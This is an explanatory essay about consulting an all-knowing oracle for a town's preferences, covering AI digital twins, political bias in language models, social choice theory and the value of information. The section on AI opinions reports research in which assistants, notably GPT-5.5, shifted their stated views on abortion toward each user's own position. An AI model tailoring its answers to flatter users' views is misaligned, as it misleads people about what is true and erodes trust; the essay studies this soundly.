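Always choosing the most common answer gets 59.3% right, which is already about 75% of people's own consistency, so a relative score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Demographic facts add only about one percentage point. The interview and survey answers together close about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own repeat answer. The last row shows how much the date of a question can matter, since participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks.

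The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do. Participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share or whether to trust another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richest simulation's predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. A town that defined preferences by choices would therefore get little help from such a system.

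A tougher test used twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which covers 2,058 US respondents and more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins had earlier reached an accuracy of about 72%, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same respondents to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The researchers scored each twin by how close its answers were to its human's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 scores 0.833.

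The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations that used only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Detailed personal data helped only slightly in telling people apart. The correlation between the twins' and humans' answers was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone. The twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average from a sample of ten people, so the town could do as well by asking ten residents at random.

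The studies differ in their models, questions and scoring, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Peng and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1, an older model, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did little better. Their results are probably the better guide for the town, because its choice between a particular clinic, school and park is a new question, unlike any in a standard survey.

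Recent work also suggests that groups are easier to predict than individuals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built simulated respondents from a Dutch panel's earlier answers. These came closer to the overall spread of later answers, especially on stable attitudes and values, but were still limited in predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and warns that a low average error can be misleading. A model can achieve a low average error by predicting roughly the average answer for everybody, which would hide the residents who disagree with their neighbours.

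### Whether AI systems have opinions

The assumption that the oracle has no opinions fits current language models poorly. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The consumer apps declined to recommend anyone when Convovo asked them directly.

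AI systems' restraint about giving opinions on contested questions is a matter of policy. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which an imaginary user revealed a view and then asked for the system's own. When asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all six adjusted their answers to the user's taste. On abortion, they differed from one another. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answers moved towards the user's view. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average answer was 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.

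An average score can hide this behaviour. As Timoneda points out, a system that refuses everyone and one that agrees with everyone could both average 5. Neither would be much like the oracle, which would answer any descriptive question and give the same answer no matter who asked.

In ordinary use, the effect of the user's identity seems to be small. Just before the midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask their own accounts election questions, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, mostly through changes in emphasis. Users would be unlikely to notice such a small shift,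 and could not see the answers other people got.

A model's measured leanings depend on the wording of the question, much as people's preferences do. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and all of them came out left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. They agreed most with centrist parties, and their positions on the questionnaire did not predict their votes. Two models voted no on more than 80% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. One of them, made by Mistral, gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages only half the time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight smaller models in 14 languages and likewise found that instructions, language and answer format strongly affected their apparent politics.

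A length limit may also make answers more one-sided. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models more than two dozen political questions. It requested 30-word answers, which journalists then rated, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Thirty words leave little room for both sides, but the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both in 93% of its answers.

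Developers have tried to train models to be even-handed. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic tests for it with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, and reports a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

Scores depend heavily on the test. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 95% on Anthropic's test but about 52% on the one in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which checks whether a model helps both sides equally and in the same tone. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025), and choosing one is partly a value judgement. Even a perfect score would only show that a model treats the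 two sides alike, which a model with strong leanings could learn to do.

A model's leanings can also distort its predictions of what other people want. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more trusting than the humans they imitated and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. A town that consulted such twins might overestimate support for the clinic. Park and colleagues found almost no liberal or conservative shift in their newer simulations, so this distortion is not inevitable. But neither result is much evidence about a particular town, so the residents would have to check the predictions by asking some of their neighbours.

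## Getting one answer from many people's preferences

Suppose the residents have settled whose preferences count and how to word the request, using a combination of settings not shown in the earlier table. They ask the oracle how each of them ranks the clinic (A), the school (B) and the park (C), and it reports these rankings.

| Residents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Clinic | School | Park |
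| 15 | Clinic | Park | School |
| 30 | School | Park | Clinic |
| 13 | Park | Clinic | School |
| 21 | Park | School | Clinic |

The residents accept every figure in the table but still don't know what to build. They need an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. However, several reasonable rules give different answers.

### Three rules and three winners

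The simplest rule counts first choices. The clinic gets 36, the park 34 and the school 30, so the clinic wins. But 51 residents rank the clinic last, and it would lose to the park by 64 to 36 in a vote between the two.

Another rule is to compare the projects two at a time and look for one that a majority prefers to each of the others. The school has the fewest first choices, but it beats both the clinic and the park by 51 to 49.

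The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, awards points to each option for its position in each person's ranking. If each resident gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last, the clinic gets 85, the school 102 and the park 113. The park wins largely because only 21 residents put it last.

The oracle can't say which of these results is the will of the town, because that phrase doesn't specify a rule for combining the rankings. Two residents can agree about all 100 rankings and still disagree about which result to choose. One who thinks a majority should always get its way will favour the school, while one who thinks the town should avoid building what many people dislike may favour the park.

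The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose an architect adds a fourth plan (D), for a school that costs as much as the first but has fewer classrooms. Every resident ranks it immediately below the original school and keeps the other three in the same order. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the Borda count now gives the clinic 134, the school 202, the park 162 and D 102. The school has overtaken the park, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The change comes from the scoring, not from psychology as in the attraction effect. The 51 residents who prefer the school to the park now rank D between them, so each gives the school one more point over the park than before, which turns its 11-point deficit into a 40-point lead.

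The fourth plan doesn't change the majority comparisons between the other projects, and it loses to the original school by 100 to 0. But majority comparisons don't always produce a winner. Suppose two of the 21 residents in the last row of the table still ranked the park first but now preferred the clinic to the school. The clinic would then beat the school by 51 to 49, the school would still beat the park by 51 to 49, and the park would still beat the clinic by 64 to 36. Whichever project the town built, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, described such cycles in 1785.

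### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda studied particular rules. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule might satisfy and asked whether any rule could satisfy them all. His theorem covers every rule that takes the rankings of a finite number of people, with ties allowed, and returns a result for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, which states that no rule satisfies all five conditions below if there are more than two options.

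| Condition | What it requires in the town |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. Each resident can rank three projects in 13 ways, counting ties, so there are 13¹⁰⁰ combinations. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every resident strictly prefers one project to another, the rule ranks it higher. |
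| Non-dictatorship | There is no resident whose strict preferences the rule always follows, whatever everyone else prefers. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of any two projects depends only on how each resident ranks those two. If every resident ranks the school and the park the same way in two combinations, the rule must order them the same way in both. |

The proof shows that a rule satisfying the other four conditions must have a dictator. A group of residents is decisive if the rule ranks one project above another whenever everyone in the group prefers it. Weak Pareto makes the whole town decisive. Any decisive group with more than one member can be split into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the projects A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and everybody outside the group ranks them C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the rule must put B above C. Since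 the result is a ranking, it must also put either A above C or B above A. Only the first part prefers A to C, and only the second prefers B to A, so one part has prevailed against everybody else. Independence and weak Pareto imply that a group that must prevail in this way on one pair of projects is decisive on every pair. The decisive group therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single person, who is the dictator.

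Each of the three rules breaks at least one condition. Majority comparison can produce a cycle, so it fails social ordering. Counting first choices fails independence. If the 30 residents who rank the school first moved the park above the school, the park would overtake the clinic, even though nobody would have changed how they rank the park against the clinic.

The Borda count also fails independence in the strict sense, which concerns changes in people's rankings of a fixed list of options. With all four plans on the list, the park beats the original school by 213 points to 202 if everyone ranks the inferior school last. If everyone instead ranks the inferior school just below the original school, the original school beats the park by 202 to 162. The result reverses even though no resident changes their preference between the original school and the park.

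Arrow wrote that the conditions "are of course value judgments" and that people could question them. The town can therefore still choose, but the theorem shows that any rule the residents adopt will lack some property that many of them would probably have wanted.

### What an all-knowing oracle changes

An oracle solves one problem of ordinary elections, which is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the residents filled in Borda ballots themselves. If they all answered truthfully, the park would win, although 21 residents rank the clinic first and the park last. If 12 of those 21 falsely put the school first and the clinic second, the school would beat the park by 114 points to 113, which all 21 would prefer.

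Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance, either lets one voter dictate the result, allows at most two possible winners, or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when critics complained that voters could manipulate the Borda count, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that he meant it for honest people. An oracle avoids the problem because it knows the townspeople's true rankings without asking for them, so nobody has a chance to misreport.

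Arrow's problem doesn't depend on anybody lying. Arrow asked how to get from "a set of known individual tastes" to a social decision. He required a rule to cover every combination of rankings because people choose the rule before they know one another's preferences. But once the oracle has reported the actual rankings, the residents need a result only for those. Majority comparison gives them a usable ranking, with the school first, the park second and the clinic last.

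The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson defended an approach of this sort, which doesn't require society's rankings under different sets of preferences to be related in any particular way. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it, which leaves the residents free to choose a ranking but gives them no reason to choose one over another. The Borda count also produces a ranking from the same reports, with the park first. To justify either rule, a resident would probably have to explain why it would also be fair if people's preferences were different. Serge Kolm has suggested that hypothetical preferences matter for this reason even when the actual ones are known.

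Robert Parks, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, also proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike if people's preferences follow the same pattern in both. Samuelson ridiculed this condition, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes giving some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against, as they would be if Paul were rich and Peter poor. A rule that depends only on the pattern of preferences can't approve the transfer in the first case and reject it in the second. The oracle knows who is poor, but the residents must decide whether that fact should count.

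An oracle also weakens the case for independence. One argument for the condition is that rules without it invite strategic voting, but the oracle prevents that. Arrow later argued that nobody could observe people's preferences about unavailable options, but the oracle knows those too. The condition has critics even without an oracle. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea to impose on ethical methods of combining preferences, and blames logical positivism's influence on economics. Gerry Mackie points out that the word "irrelevant" can mislead. In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would have excluded voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. With an oracle, the town has less reason than most electorates to avoid the Borda count. It would still have to decide which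 plans belong on the list, since adding the inferior school changes the winner.

Majority comparison would work well in towns where preferences follow a certain pattern. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that it never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With three projects, this would mean that nobody ranks the middle one last. This town's preferences don't fit the pattern, because each project is the last choice of at least 21 residents.

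### Adding up strengths of preference

Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so the residents might also ask the oracle for that. Including it in the count requires numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a standard way to get them from the risks a person would take. Suppose Ben ranks the park first, the school second and the clinic last. He is indifferent between having the school for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the park and a 70% chance of the clinic. If the oracle scores the clinic 0 for Ben and the park 10, the school must get 3, the gamble's average score. The oracle scores Ana's preferences in the same way.

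| | Clinic | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Sum | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| Ben, with every number doubled | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Sum using Ben's doubled numbers | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change any of his choices. The gamble now averages 6, which is still equal to the school's number. But the school has the highest sum with the original numbers, and the park has the highest sum with the doubled ones. Ben's choices alone don't determine which set to add to Ana's. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using numbers like these doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless there is also some way to compare one person's numbers with another's.

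In 1932 Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued that science could not compare different people's satisfaction. As Scarantino explains in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to a rich person. Robbins replied that a rich person might in principle get more satisfaction from it, and that no test could measure one person's satisfaction against another's. He admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but thought the variety of their assumptions showed that those assumptions were only conventions. He later called the comparisons value judgements.

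Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses an everyday case to defend comparing different people's utilities. Someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to a friend will naturally consider which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi assumes that people's satisfactions differ for reasons, such as their genes, education and experience, so in principle one set of psychological laws gives the utility that any person would get from any situation. He writes this as a function V(A, R), where A is the person's situation and R lists the personal characteristics that affect their responses. We know little about V, so we make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours, but Harsanyi thinks our comparisons are still meaningful.

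An oracle would make much of this dispute unnecessary. If there is a fact about whether Ana or Ben would enjoy the park more, the oracle knows it, even though economists have no test for it. Harsanyi is therefore right to treat ignorance as a practical obstacle. But the asker still has to say which quantity to compare. Ben might walk further to get the park than Ana would to get the school, while Ana might stay sad for longer than he would if they lost. The laws of psychology could predict both without settling which one measures the strength of a preference.

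Even a common scale wouldn't settle whether the residents should add the numbers. Harsanyi distinguishes comparing people's gains from comparing how well off they are. Utilitarians need the first comparison, because they add up gains. Applying a rule that favours whoever is worst off, like the one in John Rawls's theory of justice, requires the second. Suppose Ben's doubled numbers are correct and both people's scores measure how well off they would be. The park then has the higher total, but it leaves Ana at 0. The school leaves neither of them below 6. The oracle can report both facts, but the residents have to decide which matters more.

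Harsanyi also had a mathematical argument for adding. His 1955 theorem, as stated in Mongin (1994), assumes that everyone's preferences and those of a moral observer follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem rules out many ways of judging the projects, but it doesn't supply the weights. Doubling Ben's weight has the same effect as doubling his numbers.

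Many economists still side with Robbins in principle. In *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, Drakopoulos (2022) notes that most of them reject comparisons of utility between people as value judgements, even though the usual case for progressive taxation depends on such comparisons.

### Advice without comparing people

After Robbins's attack, some economists looked for a way to recommend policies without comparing people. They already had the unanimity ranking, also called the Pareto ranking after Vilfredo Pareto, which puts one option above another only if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. In the town, it puts the original school above the inferior one and ranks nothing else, because in every other pair of plans, some people prefer one and some prefer the other.

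The unanimity ranking puts a change above the status quo only if it harms nobody, and most policies hurt somebody. Baujard (2013), in *Welfare economics*, gives an extreme case in which one person owns everything. The ranking doesn't put an equal division above this, because the owner would lose. Arrow objected that there was no reason to consider only changes that harm nobody unless the status quo had some ethical claim to protection.

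In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way to rank more policies, and John Hicks took it up. Under their compensation test, a change is an improvement if the winners could repay the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Suppose the town has chosen the park and is considering switching to the clinic. If those who prefer the clinic would together pay £400,000 for the switch, and those who prefer the park would accept £300,000 to allow it, the switch passes. Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether the losers should actually be paid. Hicks called the test "perfectly objective", which Medema (2023), in *Welfare Economics*, connects with the payments being hypothetical.

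Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can contradict itself. Suppose there are only two residents and two goods, hours of nursing and hours of tutoring. State I, which resembles building the clinic, provides two hours of nursing and one of tutoring. State II, which resembles building the school, provides one hour of nursing and two of tutoring. In both states, person 1 receives all the nursing and person 2 all the tutoring. Person 1 values an hour of tutoring twice as much as an hour of nursing, and person 2 does the reverse. If *x* is a person's hours of nursing and *y* their hours of tutoring, person 1's utility is *x* + 2*y* and person 2's is 2*x* + *y*.

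| | Person 1 has (*x*, *y*) | Person 2 has (*x*, *y*) | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State I | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| State II | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| State II after a swap | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| State I after a swap | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |

Moving from state I to state II hurts person 1 and helps person 2. But in state II, person 2 could compensate person 1 by swapping the tutoring for the nursing. Their utilities would then be 4 and 2, both higher than the 2 and 1 they had in state I, so state II passes the test against state I.

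Moving from state II to state I, person 1 gains and person 2 loses this time. If they swapped goods in state I, their utilities would be 2 and 4, compared with 1 and 2 in state II, so both would be better off. State I therefore passes the test against state II, and an adviser who followed the test would recommend moving from each state to the other.

In both states, the two people could make a trade that benefits them both, but the contradiction doesn't depend on this. Suppose that in state I person 1 has one hour of each good and person 2 has the other hour of nursing, while in state II person 1 has half an hour of tutoring and person 2 has everything else. No trade would then benefit both people in either state, yet each state would still pass the test against the other.

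Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and the reverse change fail it. But as Scarantino recounts, economists found further limits, and Samuelson showed in 1950 that compensation tests can rank policies only in special cases. In the same year, Ian Little made the more basic objection that recommending a policy because the winners *could* compensate the losers assumes that this possibility makes the policy desirable, which is a value judgement. The losers have no reason to accept that judgement, since they never receive the money. Robbins later described the work on compensation as largely wasted effort.

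The test also favours rich residents, because a pound means less to them than to poor ones. Despite these objections, the compensation test remains economists' working standard for policy, according to Medema, and it underlies much cost-benefit analysis.

The oracle could make actual compensation much easier. A resident who expects to receive money has a reason to exaggerate their loss, but the oracle knows the smallest payment each person would accept. The town could therefore ask whether some set of payments would make everyone prefer the clinic to the park. If so, and if the winners actually paid, the clinic with those payments would rank above the park by unanimity. But usually many sets of payments would work, each dividing the gains differently. Arrow pointed out that even if everyone could gain from abolishing a tax, society would still need a way to choose who gained most.

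### Whether unanimity is a value judgement

Economists have argued for decades about whether rejecting an option, such as the inferior school, requires a value judgement even when nobody prefers it to the original. *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics* (Hands, 2013) describes a bad-tempered exchange in the 1990s between Blaug and Pieter Hennipman. Blaug thought the Pareto criterion relied on three value judgements: that people are the best judges of their own welfare, that social welfare depends only on the welfare of individuals, and that nobody may compare one person's welfare with another's.

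Hennipman replied that economists could treat efficiency as a goal somebody might have, and work out how to achieve it without endorsing it. He also didn't think efficiency was always good, since one might well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one. Hands concludes that the two men were often arguing about different things. Both have a point in the town's case. The oracle can confirm that every resident prefers the original school, because that is a descriptive statement. It is a value judgement to conclude that the town should therefore not build the inferior one, though few residents would reject it.

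Sen found a case where many people would reject following a unanimous preference. In 1970 he proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give individuals the final say over their own private affairs, if people may have any preferences and the results must not form a cycle. The conflict needs only two people. Suppose the town has one free place in a dance class, and the only possible outcomes are that Ruth takes it, Sam takes it, or it stays empty. Ruth disapproves of dancing. She would most like the place to stay empty, but would rather take it herself than let Sam enjoy it. Sam loves dancing, but would enjoy seeing Ruth in the class even more. He would least like the place to stay empty.

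| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Empty | Ruth dances | Sam dances |
| Sam | Ruth dances | Sam dances | Empty |

If Ruth decides whether she dances, an empty place ranks above Ruth dancing, and if Sam decides whether he dances, Sam dancing ranks above an empty place. But both prefer Ruth dancing to Sam dancing, so by unanimity Ruth dancing ranks above Sam dancing, and the three rankings form a cycle.

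The residents could ignore a unanimous preference when it depends on meddling. Sam would then take the place, since he wants to dance and Ruth doesn't. Or they could let Ruth agree to dance if Sam stays away. This deal respects both their choices at the time, but someone may later have to make Ruth go to a class she hates. Either way, the residents have to decide what kind of control people should have over their own lives. The oracle can tell them that the preference is unanimous, but not whether unanimity should outweigh Ruth's wish to be left alone.

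The choice between the clinic, the school and the park is a public matter, so this conflict may not arise there. It could arise if the town asked the oracle who should attend the new school or use the new clinic.

### Questions that don't require a winner

The residents can still learn a good deal without choosing a rule. They can ask, "For which plans is there another that someone prefers and nobody likes less?" The answer is the inferior school. Nobody would lose by giving up the chance to build it, but if the town used the Borda count, removing it would change the winner from the school to the park, which 51 residents rank lower. The residents should therefore agree, before counting anything, whether to remove such plans.

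The residents can also ask who would gain and who would lose if the town built one project instead of another. Building the school instead of the clinic would please 51 residents and disappoint 49. The oracle can name them and say how each of the 49 would be worse off, such as by having to travel an hour to see a doctor, and how much money would make up for it. Since the answer depends on what each project is compared with, the residents should ask about every pair of projects, and also compare each project with building nothing.

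A third request is for the winning project under each rule that any resident considers fair. Samuelson thought economists could legitimately study the consequences of a value judgement without sharing it, and the oracle can do the same. The table below adds a run-off between the two projects with the most first choices.

| Rule | Winner among the original three | Winner with the inferior school added |
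|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Clinic | Clinic |
| Run-off between the top two | Park | Park |
| Majority comparison of every pair | School | School |
| Borda count | Park | School |

The residents can also ask how secure each result is. If two residents changed their minds, the majority comparison could have no winner, so the school's claim is fragile.

The rules do not all select the same project, so the residents must choose between them, and publishing the table may make that choice harder. A resident who cares only about the project will support whichever rule selects their favourite, so an argument about rules will repeat the argument about the clinic, the school and the park. The residents could avoid some of this by choosing a rule before the oracle reveals anyone's ranking, which is the order Arrow assumes. They would also have to fix the list of plans in advance, because under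 the Borda count an architect who knew the rankings could change the winner by adding a plan that nobody wanted.

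## Asking for knowledge that is useful whatever one's goals

Residents who can't agree on a goal, or on a rule for combining their preferences, could put off that argument and ask the oracle for knowledge that would help whichever side wins. People who want the clinic and people who want the park would all plan better if they knew whether the river would flood. Decision theory has an exact test for whether one question is at least as useful as another for every goal. In most pairs, neither question passes, so the residents usually still have to decide whose goals to serve first.

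### Questions as divisions of states

Suppose only two things about the town's future are uncertain: whether the river will flood and whether the population will grow. There are then four possible states: flood with growth, flood without growth, growth without a flood, and neither. "Will the river flood?" divides these states into two groups of two, one where the true answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". "Will the population grow?" divides them differently. Asking both questions puts each state in its own group.

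Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, two philosophers of language, proposed in 1984 that the meaning of a question is always a division like this, called a partition. Each group corresponds to one complete answer, no two groups overlap, and together they cover every possibility. One division is finer than another if each of its groups fits inside a group of the other. In *Comparing Questions and Answers*, van Rooij (2009) explains that a finer question is more informative because anyone who knows its answer also knows the answer to the coarser question, whatever the world is like.

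Some questions fit this theory badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of conditional questions, such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" If both come, the complete true answer could be that both are coming, or only that Bill comes if Ann does. If Ann stays at home, the complete true answer is presumably that she isn't coming, which makes the question moot without settling what the asker wanted to know. This matters to the residents because they often want to know what would happen if they built something. They can avoid the problem by including such facts in the description of each state, such as what the bus company would do if there were a clinic, even if the town never builds one.

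### What an answer is worth

A decision problem is a set of available actions with a payoff for each action in each possible state. Someone who also knows how likely each state is can work out the average payoff of every action and choose the highest. The value of a question is the amount by which this average rises if the person hears the answer before choosing:

value of Q = Σ P(q) × max EU(a | q) − max EU(a)

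Here P(q) is the probability of answer q, EU(a) is the average payoff of action a, and EU(a | q) is its average payoff once the person knows q. The sum covers all possible answers, and each "max" is the average payoff of the best available action.

In an example from van Rooij, John is in love with Mary and wonders whether to go to a party. Going is worth 12 to him if she is there and would welcome his advances, 2 if she is there and would turn him down, and 0 if she isn't there. Staying at home is worth 8 if she isn't there and 0 if she is. There is a 50% chance that Mary will come and, independently, a 50% chance that she would welcome him. Going averages 3.5 and staying averages 4, so he stays.

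Suppose John could first learn whether Mary would welcome him. If she would, the value of going rises to 6 and he goes. If she wouldn't, it falls to 1 and he stays at home, which is worth 4, as he would have done anyway. The question is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 − 4 = 1, although he learns nothing about whether she will be there. A question has value only if some answer would change what the person does. Its value can't be negative, because the person can always ignore the answer.

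### One yes-or-no answer

Suppose the four states of the town are equally likely. Some residents farm by the river and have to guess whether it will flood. Others are thinking of opening shops and have to guess whether the town will grow. A correct guess is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth nothing, so each resident can expect 5 without help.

| What the residents ask | Worth to a farmer | Worth to a shopkeeper |
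|---|---|---|
| Will it flood? | 5 | 0 |
| Will the town grow? | 0 | 5 |
| Will there be both a flood and growth? | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Will exactly one of the two happen? | 0 | 0 |
| Will it flood, and separately, will the town grow? | 5 | 5 |

The last row needs two answers and gives everyone what they want. If the oracle will give only one yes-or-no answer, the residents have to choose one of the other rows. Asking about the flood lets every farmer guess correctly but doesn't help the shopkeepers.

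The third row is a compromise that helps a farmer and a shopkeeper equally but doesn't help everyone. The answer has a one-in-four chance of being "yes", and the farmer then knows for certain that the river will flood. After a "no", a flood is only one-third likely, so the farmer guesses that there won't be one and is right two times in three. Overall, the farmer is right three-quarters of the time and can expect 7.5, as can the shopkeeper. A resident who has to guess whether the town will both escape the flood and fail to grow gains nothing, because neither answer would change that guess.

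No single yes-or-no question is worth more than 5 to one farmer and one shopkeeper together, so the residents can only decide how to divide the benefit. If there are 70 farmers and 30 shopkeepers, the flood question is worth 350 in total, the compromise 250 and the growth question 150. Residents who want the largest total will ask about the flood, and those who think everybody should get something will prefer the compromise. They still have to agree on how to combine people's interests, even if 10 means the same to everyone.

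A question can be more informative but less useful, so measuring information doesn't settle the argument. Information theory measures a question by its entropy, the average of −log₂ *p* over its possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each answer. "Will exactly one of the two happen?" has an entropy of one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can have, but is useless to both farmers and shopkeepers. The compromise helps both groups, although its entropy is only 0.81 bits.

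### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. His theorem also covers unreliable evidence, but questioning an all-knowing oracle requires only a special case, which van Rooij credits to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. In this case, one question is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when it divides the possible states of the world at least as finely.

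Anyone who hears the answer to the finer question can work out the answer to the coarser one and act on that, so the finer question can't be worth less. To prove the converse, suppose the first question is not at least as fine as the second. Then at least one answer to the first leaves the answer to the second in doubt. Someone who only needs to guess the answer to the second question would always succeed by asking it but would sometimes fail by asking the first, so the second is worth more to them.

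Green and Stokey note that it is easy to tell by inspection whether one division is finer than another, whereas comparing two unreliable sources generally means checking whether a system of inequalities has a solution. The flood question and the growth question each split a group that the other keeps together, so neither is finer, and each must be better for somebody.

Only a question whose answer distinguishes every possible state is at least as useful to everyone as any other question. In the small example, that takes two yes-or-no answers. For the real town, it would take something like Wittgenstein's big book. Even the list of four states reflects a choice about what to include. It leaves out where the herons will nest, so complete answers to both questions would be no use to a resident who cares mainly about herons.

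Eichberger and Pasichnichenko point out in *Value of Partial Information* that the theorem applies only to people who maximise expected utility and know how the possible answers relate to the states. The theorem also assumes that hearing the answer costs nothing and leaves the available actions and their payoffs unchanged. This is reasonable when one person asks in private, but it can fail when the whole town hears the answer.

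### A page of obvious discoveries

In *What would you ask an Oracle?*, Strozek's own request is meant to get useful knowledge without naming a goal. He would give the oracle a sheet of paper and ask it to write down "the most obvious things we humans haven't discovered yet", filling the sheet. By "obvious" he means things that make people wonder why nobody thought of them before. The oracle would rank them by how obvious they are or by how much they would shock mankind.

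Because the request sets no target, the oracle can't meet it with a disastrous plan like the traffic ban. Asking for obvious things also deals with Strozek's worry that some answers would be beyond human understanding, since people only say "of course!" to things they understand. Readers could probably check many of the discoveries themselves. A farmer, a shopkeeper and a nurse might all find something useful on the page.

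But what seems obviously useful depends on the reader. A chemist might immediately see the use of a new way to join two molecules, while it would mean nothing to anyone else. The asker can fix this by naming the readers, since the oracle can predict how each of them would react. Selecting discoveries by that reaction at all is harder to justify. A better way to stack chairs might be chosen over a cure for a common disease if the cure took a year of study to understand, and a hospital patient would have good reason to prefer the cure.

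Strozek's two ways of ordering the list could also produce different pages, because the discovery that would shock people most might be one that hardly anybody would call obvious. The order affects which discoveries people see, and not only which they read first, because the oracle has just one sheet to fill.

The length of the page also affects the choice of discoveries. If one discovery takes a whole page to explain and twenty others take a sentence each, the asker has to say whether to include the long one or the twenty. The asker also has to say what counts as one discovery, because the oracle could list a general principle once or fill the page with fifty inventions that follow from it.

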